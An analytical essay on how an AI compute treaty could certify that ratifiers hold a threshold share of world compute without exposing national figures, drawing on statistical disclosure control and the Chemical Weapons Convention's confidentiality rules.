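# Keeping National AI Compute Figures Confidential While Certifying a Treaty Threshold

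## What must be certified and why states would want their figures kept secret

After governments sign a multilateral treaty, each state must still consent to be bound, usually by ratification, a formal act that follows whatever approval its constitution requires. (Acceptance, approval and accession have the same legal effect, according to the treaty glossary of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.) The state then sends the document recording its consent to a depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's papers and tells other governments who has joined. Once the depositary has received enough consents of the right kind, the treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes law for the states that ratified it.

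Drafters decide what condition must be met before a treaty takes effect, and most choose a number of ratifying states. The United Nations handbook on final clauses, the closing articles that set such conditions, gives examples ranging from two states for a 1956 convention on slavery to 60 for the International Criminal Court. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would take effect 60 days after the second ratification. A depositary can certify that this kind of threshold has been met by counting the ratifications it receives.

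A simple count of ratifications could bring an AI treaty into force among states that own almost no AI hardware. Under a weighted threshold, the treaty would enter into force only once its ratifiers together held a set share of the world's compute, meaning the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI systems. Environmental treaties have used similar thresholds. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifiers, including industrialised states responsible for at least 55 percent of all industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer had a similar rule based on consumption of the controlled chemicals.

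Suppose an AI treaty takes effect when its ratifiers hold 60 percent of the world's compute. Six states ratify, each with 1 million units, in a world that holds 20 million. Their share is 30 percent, so the treaty does not take effect. A seventh state with 7 million units then ratifies, which raises the share to 65 percent and brings the treaty into effect. Whoever certifies that result needs the seven national figures and also the 7 million units held by everyone else, including governments that never intend to join and have no obligation to give the treaty body information. If the outsiders actually hold 10 million, the ratifiers' share is under 57 percent and the certification was wrong.

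Kyoto's drafters avoided this difficulty by freezing the data. Article 25 defines the emissions total as the amounts that industrialised parties had already reported under the parent climate convention by the day they adopted the protocol. A frozen table would work badly for compute because capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, a two-year-old table would show less than a tenth of actual capacity. So the certifier probably needs fresh declarations, which are states' formal reports of their figures.

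Those declarations would have to arrive before the treaty enters into force, when it may not yet have a secretariat, the permanent staff who would handle them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a state declares its stocks within 30 days after the convention enters into force for it, when the convention's secrecy rules already apply. International law allows some provisions to apply earlier. Clauses on the depositary's functions and on the manner of entry into force do so automatically, and states can agree to apply other parts of a treaty provisionally. But a state can normally end provisional application by notifying the depositary. Drafters would therefore need some further undertaking, perhaps a separate agreement, to keep a government bound to secrecy if it read its rivals' figures and then left the treaty process.

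### What the figure counts

AI chips differ too much in computing power for a simple count to be a useful measure. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 runs at about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects rated speed, but actual performance varies with the task.

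Assigning chips to states is harder than adding them up. A treaty has to credit each chip to one state, but a chip may belong to an American cloud company, stand in Malaysia and serve a Chinese customer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and reports that Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents out of some 20 million. That count leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, or 15 percent of the world's stock, which is easily enough to decide whether a treaty takes effect.

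Whether compute is counted by owner or by location matters less for the United States. Five American companies own 71 percent of world compute, by Epoch AI's estimate, and almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Under either rule, a threshold much above 30 percent cannot be met unless the United States ratifies.

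### What a national total reveals

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, and Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's compute. An American total would mostly reflect these firms' holdings. Each firm knows its own holdings, so it could learn more from the total than an outsider could. In a small state with a single large operator, the national figure would be nearly the same as the company's.

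The commercial objection to disclosure is real but modest, at least for the United States. Rivals and investors already have estimates drawn from earnings reports, analysts and the press. Epoch, for example, estimates Google's own TPU chips at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. An exact national total would make the industry's rough knowledge more precise.

China has more to lose from disclosing a precise figure, because its total bears on export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but some are smuggled in. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's compute, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. An official Chinese total would narrow the range, because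 an American analyst could subtract licensed imports and estimated domestic production, then treat most of the remainder as smuggled.

Beijing would dislike revealing the remainder whatever its size, because a large one would strengthen the case in Washington for tougher enforcement and a small one would suggest that the controls work. Kyle Chan argued that they do work when he told a US House committee in April 2026 that they were among the reasons Chinese AI developers are short of compute. China could leave the smuggled chips out of its declaration, but the declaration would then be false under any rule that counts all chips on its territory.

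Ordinary statistics have already revealed some of this trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In research listed under Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz found the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

A national compute total can also reveal military capacity. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military applications. The same AI chips can run a shopping assistant or a targeting system, so the total puts an upper limit on what a government could requisition in a crisis. A report by Janet Egan for CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treats the US lead in compute as a matter of national security. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade networks, found that most of the Chinese institutions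 it identified as buyers of restricted chips have ties to the government and the defence industry.

A national total sets an upper limit on the compute a state's armed forces could use, but it does not show how much they actually use. If the total includes classified machines, a rival that knows the state's commercial sector well can estimate the secret part by subtraction, but if the treaty exempts those machines, the "world total" is incomplete. Robert Trager of Oxford University has conceded, in remarks recorded in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), that national security may require exceptions to reporting.

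### Totals, sites and uses

A compute treaty could require states to declare much more than their total compute. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, obliges states to specify the "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory" of their weapons. Of these three, a compute threshold strictly requires only the quantity.

The difference matters because a list of sites shows an adversary where to send saboteurs or missiles, while a record of use also reveals what companies are building. Even a coarse record, such as the split between research and serving users, would be valuable to a competitor. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, after research took the larger share the year before. A national total reveals neither where compute is nor what it is used for. It does not even show how much of a country's compute goes to advanced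 AI development, since, as Epoch AI points out, a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the leading developers. Other proposals call for records of use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, would have a technical body receive information on declared training runs and oversee the larger ones.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat declarations of use as more sensitive than declarations of ownership. Declarations of use would contain model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system) and algorithms, which are AI companies' core property and directly useful to whoever obtains them. Declarations of ownership, which in their scheme cover data centres, give a competitor much less. They concede that an enemy could use ownership data to pick military targets,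 but reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger, and that deterrence and physical shielding reduce the risk. Both of those states had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which a small state with one big data centre lacks. But a bare total gives no locations, so the argument that ownership data is less sensitive applies more strongly to a total than to the data-centre declarations that Baker and colleagues had in mind.

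The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, takes a less relaxed view. They expect the tension between transparency and security to be worst where basic facts such as location or compute capacity could reveal other strategic information. The two views are closer than they look, because Baker and colleagues are comparing capacity with model weights, which are far more sensitive than almost anything else, while the Board is describing what governments may resist disclosing, which can include a number that is only moderately sensitive.

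### Who would see it, and under what rule

The harm from disclosing a figure depends on who sees it. Secretariat staff have the best claim to see the figures, because under most arrangements somebody must add them up, but staff are also nationals of particular states, and a foreign intelligence service may try to recruit them. The other parties to the treaty have a stake in the result because certification makes their promises binding, but some of them will be one another's main rivals. States outside the treaty would learn as much as the parties while declaring nothing themselves, which would reward them for staying out. The public includes competitors, investors and every intelligence service, as well as independent researchers who might notice a false declaration.

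Drafters have six broad ways of dividing access among these audiences, and they can combine them.

| Option | How it works | Who learns a state's exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The treaty body publishes every national figure. | Everyone |
| Secretariat-only access | Staff receive the exact figures and announce only whether the ratifiers have reached the threshold. | Secretariat staff |
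| Bands | Each state reports a range, such as 1 to 2 million H100-equivalents, in place of a number. | Nobody outside that state |
| Published aggregates | Staff add the figures together and publish only totals for groups of states or for the world. | Secretariat staff |
| Confidentiality annex | A binding attachment to the treaty sets levels of secrecy, rules on who may read each level, and penalties for leaks. | Whoever the annex admits, which may include other parties |
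| Cryptographic computation | States run a joint calculation that yields the result while each state's input stays hidden from the others. | Nobody outside that state |

Some of these ideas already appear in proposals for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for instance, suggests that allied states share limited, aggregated information about their data centres. Even the more protective options can reveal individual figures when the group is small or one member is very large.

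Secrecy also reduces trust, because the fewer people see a figure, the fewer can check it. A government can ratify the treaty and understate its compute to delay it, or overstate its compute to hurry it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) formally models this kind of problem. One state may arm in secret while another watches. If the first opens itself to monitoring, it is more likely to be caught cheating, but the watcher may also learn things that would help it in a war. A deal survives only if monitoring reveals enough to deter cheating but not so much that the watcher is tempted to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions. The paper counts voluntary reports as a form of monitoring, because a reader can infer things from them that the reporting state never intended to reveal.

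Their historical cases suggest how serious this problem is. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use the findings against Saddam Hussein's government, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weakness. In a later book, Vaynman adds that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to accept agreements, some with light monitoring and others with intensive checks, so the balance can change.

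A compute declaration is less intrusive than a weapons inspection because it sends no foreigners into a state's buildings, but it is also much easier to fake. The most successful interwar limits covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage, and most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each side could monitor alone. Large data centres may be partly like warships, since they are big, they draw a great deal of power, and intelligence agencies can look for them. A government with a good independent estimate of its rival's compute could use it to test the rival's declaration, but only if the rules let it read the declaration. If only the secretariat can read declarations, the government has to trust the staff to spot a false figure. To do that, the staff would probably need the list of sites that states were supposed to avoid handing over by declaring only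 a total.

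## What a published total, a band or a yes-or-no answer gives away

Even if the secretariat never leaks a declaration, the treaty body has to announce a result, and other governments can use it to infer confidential figures. The simplest method is residual disclosure, which means finding a secret figure by subtracting known figures from a published total. How much a rival can learn depends on what the treaty body publishes and what the rival already knows.

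In an invented example, the world has 100 units of compute, so each unit is 1 percent of the total. The treaty takes effect when its ratifiers hold 60 percent.

| State | A | B | C | D | E | F | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute held (invented) | 55 | 20 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Having one very large holder is realistic, given the American share of real compute.

### Running totals

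If C, D, E, B and A ratify in that order and the depositary publishes the combined total each time, the totals are 8, 14, 19, 39 and 94. The first total is C's figure. Subtracting each total from the next gives 6 for D, 5 for E, 20 for B and 55 for A. Anyone can therefore work out what each ratifier holds, even though the depositary publishes only totals.

States can make it harder to work out any one state's figure by subtraction if they ratify together. The 2010 HNS Protocol, a treaty on compensation for accidents with hazardous cargo at sea, could take effect only once importers in the ratifying states had received 40 million tonnes of such cargo in a year. Eight early members reported a total of 22,153,250 tonnes for 2024, according to the HNS Convention's *IMO publishes Circular confirming 2024 HNS contributing cargo reports* (2025). Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden then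 joined in April 2026. The treaty's depositary is the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. Its first circular on the four newcomers, *HNS.2/Circ.17* (2026), gave only their combined figure of 27,843,245 tonnes, which does not reveal each state's share. The individual figures were not confidential, however, and IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) later published them all, from 3.0 million tonnes for Germany to 11.5 million for the Netherlands.

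The same treaty shows that subtraction can work even with an old total. All twelve members together reported 49,484,117 tonnes for 2025. Subtracting the eight early members' total for 2024 leaves a figure within 2 percent of the newcomers' true one, because the early members' cargo had barely changed in a year. Compute grows far faster, so subtracting a year-old total would leave the newcomer's holdings mixed with everyone else's growth. An analyst could partly correct for that with published growth rates, and would hardly need to if two states ratified a few weeks apart.

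Ratifying together protects a state better than growth does, but it protects a very large state poorly. If B and A ratify on the same day, the total rises from 19 to 94, and anyone with a rough idea of the two countries can tell that most of the 75 added units belong to A.

### Subtracting one's own figure

Publishing a single total only once prevents comparisons over time. Suppose the ratifiers are A, B and C and the published total is 83. An outsider learns only that A holds no more than 83. B can subtract its own 20 and conclude that A holds no more than 63, which is 8 units, or 14.5 percent, above A's true figure. If B and C share their figures, they can calculate A's exactly. B could do the same without C's cooperation if a spy obtained C's declaration.

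Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish total sales for an industry with a few big firms. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a European manual, describes their standard methods, and sdcTools' online guide *Magnitude tabular data* works through the formulas. The crudest rule is to publish a total only if at least three firms contributed to it, because with two contributors each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. A, B and C satisfy that rule, but B can still estimate A's figure quite closely. Offices that want to prevent close estimates therefore add a rule about concentration.

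Under the dominance rule, an office withholds a total X if the n largest contributions make up more than k percent of it:

x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) · X

With n = 1 and k = 90, the office would publish the 83, since A accounts for only 66 percent of it. But when only the largest contributor's share is tested, the second largest may still be able to estimate the largest one's figure closely. In an example from sdcTools, a total of 100,000 includes contributions of 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes easily, yet the second contributor can subtract its own figure and estimate the largest at 51,000, which is only 2 percent too high. Setting n = 2 addresses this by testing the two largest contributors' combined share. A and B make up 90 percent of the 83, so a limit of 80 percent would stop publication.

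The p-percent rule tests the runner-up's estimate directly. An office withholds the total if

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) · x₁

The left-hand side is B's error when it estimates A by subtraction. Here the error is 8 units, or 14.5 percent of 55, so the office would publish the total at p = 10 and withhold it at p = 15. The guide recommends this rule over the two-contributor dominance rule, which compares the error with the whole total and so sometimes blocks totals that are safe to publish.

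Both rules assume that B knows nothing about the smaller contributors, which is unlikely for compute. The refined (p,q) rule assumes that B can already estimate their combined holdings to within q percent. If q is 25, B can estimate C's 8 units to within 2, and therefore A's 55 to within 2. Adding D and E to the ratifiers helps only a little, because B can still estimate A's holdings to within about 5 units, or 9 percent. Even a world total would let B estimate them to within 11 or 12 percent.

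According to sdcTools, offices must keep the values of p or k secret, and the invented case shows why. If B knows that the office withholds any total that fails at p = 10, B can infer from the published total of 83 that its estimate of 63 for A is at least 10 percent too high. A can therefore hold at most 57.3, which is only 4 percent above the truth. This secrecy would be awkward for a treaty body because governments negotiate the rules they live under and would expect to see p. They would have to either give up some protection or let the secretariat choose p privately.

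Withholding a figure also fails if it can be calculated from other published figures. Suppose A keeps its holdings secret while B, C, D and E each announce theirs, perhaps because their parliaments insist. Once the depositary publishes the total of 94, anyone can subtract the four announced figures and find that A holds 55. Statisticians prevent this by also withholding a second, harmless figure, which they call secondary suppression. This works because they control the whole table, whereas a secretariat cannot stop a state from announcing its own compute.

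A state may also choose to accept the risk. Statistical offices allow a contributor to waive protection, and the rule then protects the largest contributor that has not done so. If A waives protection, the rule protects B. A can estimate B's figure by subtracting its own 55 from the total of 83, but the result, 28, is 40 percent too high, so the total passes even at p = 25. The United States might well agree to such a waiver, given how much outsiders already know about its companies' chips. Announcing its own figure would go further than a waiver and would harm others. If A announced its 55, C could subtract that and its own 8 from the total and find B's 20 exactly.

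China's bigger worry is probably that the other parties would pool their figures. If the United States, its allies and China all ratified and the depositary published their total, the United States could ask its allies for their figures, then subtract those and its own from the total to get China's. No choice of p prevents this if every other party shares its figure.

### Yes-or-no answers

The depositary could announce only whether the ratifiers have reached 60 percent. That reveals much less than a published total, but it can still limit what a country's share could be. If everyone except A has ratified and the answer is still "no", they hold less than 60 percent between them, so A must hold more than 40. This inference would hold even if cryptography hid every declaration, because it comes from the answer itself.

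The state whose ratification changes the answer learns the most. Suppose A and F ratify first. They hold 58, so the answer is "no". C then ratifies, which raises the total to 66 and changes the answer to "yes". Outsiders learn only that A and F together hold less than 60 and that all three together hold at least 60. C knows that its own contribution is 8, so A and F must hold between 52 and 60. If F shares its figure of 3 with C, they can place A between 49 and 57.

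More answers would allow closer estimates. A state that could keep revising its declaration could find the point at which "no" turns into "yes" and so work out how close the others were to the threshold. Hypothetical questions carry a similar risk, so the secretariat would have to refuse to tell a government whether its own ratification would be enough, even though that is a reasonable question. The safest practice is to accept one declaration per state for each reporting date and to give one answer when the list of ratifiers changes.

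Answering only "yes" or "no" hides how close a treaty is to its threshold, which can be useful to know. In January 2016 the Ballast Water Management Convention, which limits the spread of invasive species in ships' tanks, had not yet reached its threshold of 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage. IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* reported that the ratifiers held at most 34.56 percent and urged countries with large fleets to hurry. With a bare "no", those countries would not have known that one more ratification might be enough.

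A "no" would reveal little about the United States, because no serious estimate puts its share anywhere near as low as 40 percent. It could reveal more about China if the threshold were very high. Suppose every state except China ratified a treaty with a 90 percent threshold. Either answer would then show whether China's share exceeded 10 percent, which public estimates disagree on. A 60 percent threshold would not reveal this.

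### Bands

States could instead declare a band. Suppose the bands are 1–5, 5–10, 10–25, 25–50 and 50–75 units, a state on a boundary goes into the higher band, and "all others" counts as one state. B then declares 10–25 without having to reveal that its figure is 20.

A careful certifier has to assume the worst, which is that every ratifier sits at the bottom of its band and everyone else at the top. If L is the sum of the ratifiers' lower ends and U the sum of the non-ratifiers' upper ends, the share the ratifiers are certain to hold is

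L / (L + U)

The ratifiers' share is lowest if they are at the bottom of their bands and everyone else is at the top. The certifier can announce that the threshold has been met only if this lowest share is at least 60 percent. The reverse assumption gives the highest share they could hold.

When A and B ratify, L is 50 + 10 = 60. The upper ends for C, D, E, F and the others are 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5, so U is 40 and the certain share is exactly 60 percent. That is just enough for the treaty to take effect, although the true share is 75 percent. When A and C ratify, L and U are both 55, so the certain share is only 50 percent and the highest possible share is 79 percent. Their true share of 63 percent is enough to bring the treaty into force, but the certifier cannot determine whether the threshold has been met.

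| Ratifiers | True share | Lowest possible | Highest possible | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 75% | 60% | 85% | Met |
| A, C | 63% | 50% | 79% | None possible |
| A, C, D | 69% | 57% | 85% | None possible |
| A, C, D, E | 74% | 65% | 90% | Met |
| Everyone but A | 45% | 26% | 57% | Not met |

Bands therefore delay the treaty. A, C and D could hold 69 percent of the world's compute and still have to wait for E. Drafters could compensate by lowering the legal threshold or narrowing the bands. An independent figure for the world total would also help. If the certifier knew that the total was 100, A, C and D would pass at exactly 60 percent, though A and C alone would still fall short at 55 percent.

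Fast growth also weakens the secrecy that bands provide. If a state reports moving from the 5–10 band to the 10–25 band as soon as it crosses, its rivals learn that it has almost exactly 10 units. Declaring only once a year would hide when it crossed. But at recent growth rates, a state near the bottom of the 10–25 band could pass through it between two declarations, so the treaty would have to redraw absolute bands almost every year.

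The top band needs an upper limit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states report production of certain industrial chemicals in ranges, and the highest range is "above 100,000 tonnes". The open range works there because the convention's entry into force never depended on adding the ranges up. If the top compute band were "above 50" and A stayed out of the treaty, U would have no limit and the ratifiers' certain share would be zero, whatever they held. If the band ended at 75, the other states together would be certain to hold at least 26 percent, enough to meet a 25 percent threshold. An open band does less harm if A ratifies, because only the band's lower end then counts towards a "yes". But the certifier could never rule out that the threshold had been met, since A might hold any amount.

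### The compute of states that do not report

So far the certifier has had a figure or a band for every state in the world, but a real certifier could not count on declarations from states outside the treaty.

The HNS Protocol avoids the difficulty by requiring a fixed amount of cargo, so the depositary needs figures only from states that join. The IMO's Secretary-General accepts a ratification only if the state's cargo data comes with it, as the HNS Convention's *Report on Receipts of HNS Contributing Cargo* (2022) explains. A fixed amount of compute would soon become a much smaller share of the world total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts that total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Sixty percent of it is about 10 million, which would be only 18 percent of the world's compute after another year of 3.3-fold growth. The treaty could raise the amount each year by a formula,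 but the formula would in effect be an estimate of the world total.

If drafters want a true share, they could freeze a table in advance, as the Kyoto Protocol's drafters did. The Paris Agreement on climate change also relied on a table, published in UNFCCC's *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*. It lists the latest emissions that each government had reported by 12 December 2015, and the figures are for different years. China's is for 2005, the United States' for 2013 and Trinidad and Tobago's for 1990, while five states have no figure. According to a note under the table, the total "does not represent an accurate estimate of global greenhouse gas emissions". Governments still accepted it, but only to decide when the agreement took effect.

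A compute table could be just as rough. It would appeal to secretive states because negotiators could fill it with percentages based on public estimates, so no government would have to declare anything. Negotiators would argue over the entries, and China in particular might object to a figure that counted smuggled chips, but they could bargain over the percentages without handing over data.

National shares of compute can change quickly, which makes an old table of them unreliable. When the world's compute more than triples in a year, about 70 percent of it is newer than a year-old table, so shares depend mostly on where the latest chips went. The table would stay roughly accurate only if every country grew at about the same pace. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American owners raised their combined share from 63 to 71 percent between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Bigger jumps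 are possible. Epoch AI lists a campus planned in Abu Dhabi for 2030 that could hold 20 million H100-equivalents, more than the AI Index counts in the whole world today. That estimate is very rough, and the campus may never reach its planned size, but a table from 2026 would show almost no share for the United Arab Emirates. Growth has slowed a little. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is still fast enough to make a table unreliable within a year or two.

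Asking signatories to declare their compute would keep the figures current. A state that has signed but not yet ratified has shown some interest in the treaty, and the negotiators could make a declaration a condition of signing. Suppose A and C have ratified, B, D and E have signed and declared, and F and the rest have done neither. The declarations add up to 94 units, of which the ratifiers hold 63. The ratifiers' share stays at or above 60 percent as long as the states that haven't declared hold no more than 11 units. Those states hold 6, so the certifier needs only a rough estimate of their compute.

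If B refuses to sign, the margin shrinks, because the silent states then hold 26 units and the finding is correct only if they hold no more than 31. A signatory that wanted to block the treaty could also exaggerate its compute, which would raise the total and reduce the ratifiers' share. If B declared 31 units when it held 20, A and C would appear to have 57 percent.

For states that declare nothing, the certifier has to use outside estimates, and those for China vary widely. Epoch AI's count by owner gives just over 5 percent, while its October 2026 estimate from customs records gives about 10 percent, including chips China makes itself. An estimate for May 2025, based on the locations of large clusters, was 15 percent. These numbers differ partly because they measure different things, so drafters would have to choose a definition before choosing an estimate. The evidence behind them is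 also thin. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Chinese cluster data as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

Estimators also make ordinary mistakes. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April 2026 correction to its world total, which had been about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, too high because Epoch had subtracted Oracle's chips incorrectly. An error of that size would turn a true share of 62 percent into 59 percent and stop a treaty that should have taken effect.

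The IMO had a milder version of this problem with its ballast water convention. It took its tonnage figures from a private company, IHS Maritime & Trade. In November 2015, ratifications by Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana appeared to bring the convention just past the 35 percent of world tonnage it needed to enter into force. But some of the data were unverified, and several members' fleets had grown or shrunk since June. The Secretary-General ordered a full check of tonnage as it had stood when the three countries ratified, as IMO (2015) reported. The IMO accepted the unverified figures for calculating membership dues but not for deciding whether the convention had entered into force. The check found that the convention had fallen short. It reached the threshold in September 2016, when Finland's accession raised the share to 35.1441 percent, according to REMPEC's *Global treaty to halt invasive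 aquatic species to enter into force* (2016). Chips in a windowless building would be harder to check than merchant ships, which sail under a registered flag and call at public ports.

The certifier could combine the three sources, using declarations from ratifiers and signatories and, for all other states, the top of an agreed range of outside estimates, much as the band formula uses upper ends. How much the range matters depends on the threshold. If every state except China ratified, the ratifiers would hold 95, 90 or 85 percent of world compute on the three estimates above. A treaty with a 60 percent threshold would take effect on any of these estimates, but one with a 92 percent threshold would take effect only on the first.

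### Random noise

Statisticians sometimes protect figures by adding a small random error before publishing them. A secretariat could do the same to the ratifiers' total, so that B could no longer reliably estimate A's figure by subtracting its own from the total.

The random error added to the total has to be large to protect a large state. Suppose the secretariat wants to blur A's 55 units by about a tenth, so it draws the error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.5 units. If A and C ratify with 63 percent, the noisy total falls below 60 in about 29 percent of draws, and the treaty wrongly fails to start. If A and B ratify with 75 percent, the chance of a wrong answer is well under 1 percent. Noise is therefore likely to change the result only when the true total is close to the threshold, and the negotiators cannot know beforehand whether it will be.

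The ballast water figures show how close a real total can come to its threshold. If the published share had included a random error with a standard deviation of just 1 percentage point, a true share of 34.56 percent would have appeared to pass the 35 percent threshold about one time in three. Finland's accession, which did reach the threshold, would have appeared to fall short 44 percent of the time. An error of 1 point would also hardly protect a state the size of A. And if the secretariat drew a fresh error each time it republished the same total, readers could average 25 releases to get a figure five times as accurate as any single one.

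Governments seem unlikely to accept a treaty whose start depended partly on a random draw, given that the IMO would not rely even on figures that might contain honest mistakes. Statistical guidance from sdcTools advises keeping the highest-level totals more or less exact when altering figures, and the ratifiers' total is the highest-level figure in a compute treaty.

If the secretariat based its finding on the exact figures and added noise only to the published total, the two would sometimes be inconsistent. With A and C as the ratifiers, there would be a 29 percent chance that the secretariat would announce that the threshold had been met but publish a total below 60. A government looking for a way out of its obligations would certainly quote that total. Since the finding alone is enough for the treaty to take effect, the depositary would do better to publish no total.

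## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations that other states see and the public does not

Even if the depositary publishes no total, drafters must still decide who may read the national declarations behind its finding. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the weapons and requires their owners to destroy them. Its treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has collected declarations since 1997 and shares them with the convention's members but not with the public. The convention had 193 members at the end of 2024, according to OPCW (2025).

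### The Confidentiality Annex

The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the treaty. The Annex first limits the OPCW to requiring only the minimum information it needs to do its job. The OPCW's rules must also specify as precisely as possible what a state has to hand over. This probably takes the least effort of any protection in the Annex, because the secretariat doesn't have to prevent leaks of information it never received.

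Information becomes confidential if the state that supplied it designates it so. The Director-General, who heads the secretariat, can also treat it as confidential if a leak could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the convention. Companies cannot designate information as confidential. Greco (1991) noted this in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, while governments were still negotiating, and suggested that states should take companies' wishes into account where necessary. Under a compute treaty, the American cloud companies would likewise depend on Washington to protect a national total made up mostly of their own chips.

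Secretariat staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Each post's written description states how much its holder may see, and seniority alone gives nobody access. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities there. This gives the state time to object, for example if it suspects the employee of working for a rival's intelligence service, although the Annex gives it no veto. Employees also sign individual secrecy agreements that run until five years after they leave, but their duty under the Annex not to disclose what they learned has no end date.

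The secretariat must also store data in a form that does not directly identify the facility, as far as verification allows. Removing names would do little to keep national compute totals confidential, because the largest figure would obviously be the American one.

The Annex allows the OPCW to publish general information about how the convention is working if the member states' governing bodies have approved it. The OPCW can also release any information with the express consent of the state concerned. Otherwise, it can release classified information only through procedures the members have approved, and only as far as the convention requires. The Annex also provides for investigations of leaks and for a commission to settle disputes about them.

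### Three levels of secrecy

The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) divides confidential information into three levels according to how much harm a leak could do.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples other than declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Prejudicial to the convention, or to the interests of a state, company or citizen | General reports on the results of verification |
| Protected | May cause them substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished details of production processes |
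| Highly protected | Would cause serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Chemical samples, site plans, lists of customers |

The state that submits a declaration chooses its confidentiality level, so the policy lists states' declarations as examples at all three levels. One government can mark its figures "restricted" while another marks the same kind of figures "highly protected". If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General gives it a provisional level and consults the state. The secretariat needs the state's written consent to change the level of its information later or to declassify it. The protection lasts indefinitely unless the state has set an end date, and even declassified information needs separate approval before the OPCW can release it.

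Documents at higher levels are handled more strictly. Staff normally need a senior colleague's recorded consent to copy a highly protected document, and they must number each copy. OPCW (2008) asked governments to deliver confidential documents by hand to a particular room at headquarters, where two staff members would check the diplomat's identity card. It advised against email, post, couriers and ordinary fax. There is now also a secure electronic system, but only 66 states had active users at the end of 2024.

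When OPCW staff compile a document from confidential declarations, it normally takes at least the classification level that the declaring states chose. Under the same rule in a compute treaty, a finding that ratifiers hold 60 percent of the world's compute would start out as secret as the most secret declaration used to calculate it. A state that had second thoughts about the treaty could then try to delay it by withholding consent to publication. Drafters could avoid this with a clause requiring the depositary to announce the finding regardless of how the underlying figures are classified.

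### Why other governments see the declarations

None of the three levels keeps a declaration from the other parties. Under paragraph 2(b) of the OPCW annex, the data that parties need to be assured of one another's compliance "shall be routinely provided to them". The states' initial and annual declarations come first in the paragraph's list of such data. The policy therefore treats each party as having an "unquestionable need to know".

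The classification level a state chooses therefore affects how carefully other governments must handle its declaration, but not which governments receive it. Those governments must protect it at least as well as their own comparable secrets and explain on request how they do so. A state also cannot use classification to hide a violation.

Negotiators had a stricter draft classification, described by Greco, with four categories. One limited distribution to the secretariat and another to the states parties. In the final policy, the level of secrecy no longer determines who can see the information. Secretariat staff still keep much of what inspectors learn to themselves, but other states can see the declarations.

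One reason for sharing the declarations was that the convention relies partly on governments to police one another. Any party that suspects another of cheating at a site can request a challenge inspection by the OPCW, but it can hardly judge whether to do so without knowing what the other party has declared. Tanzman and Kellman (2000) argue in *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a state can also use a long, verified record of declarations to answer a rival's doubts, while gaps in the record might provoke an inspection.

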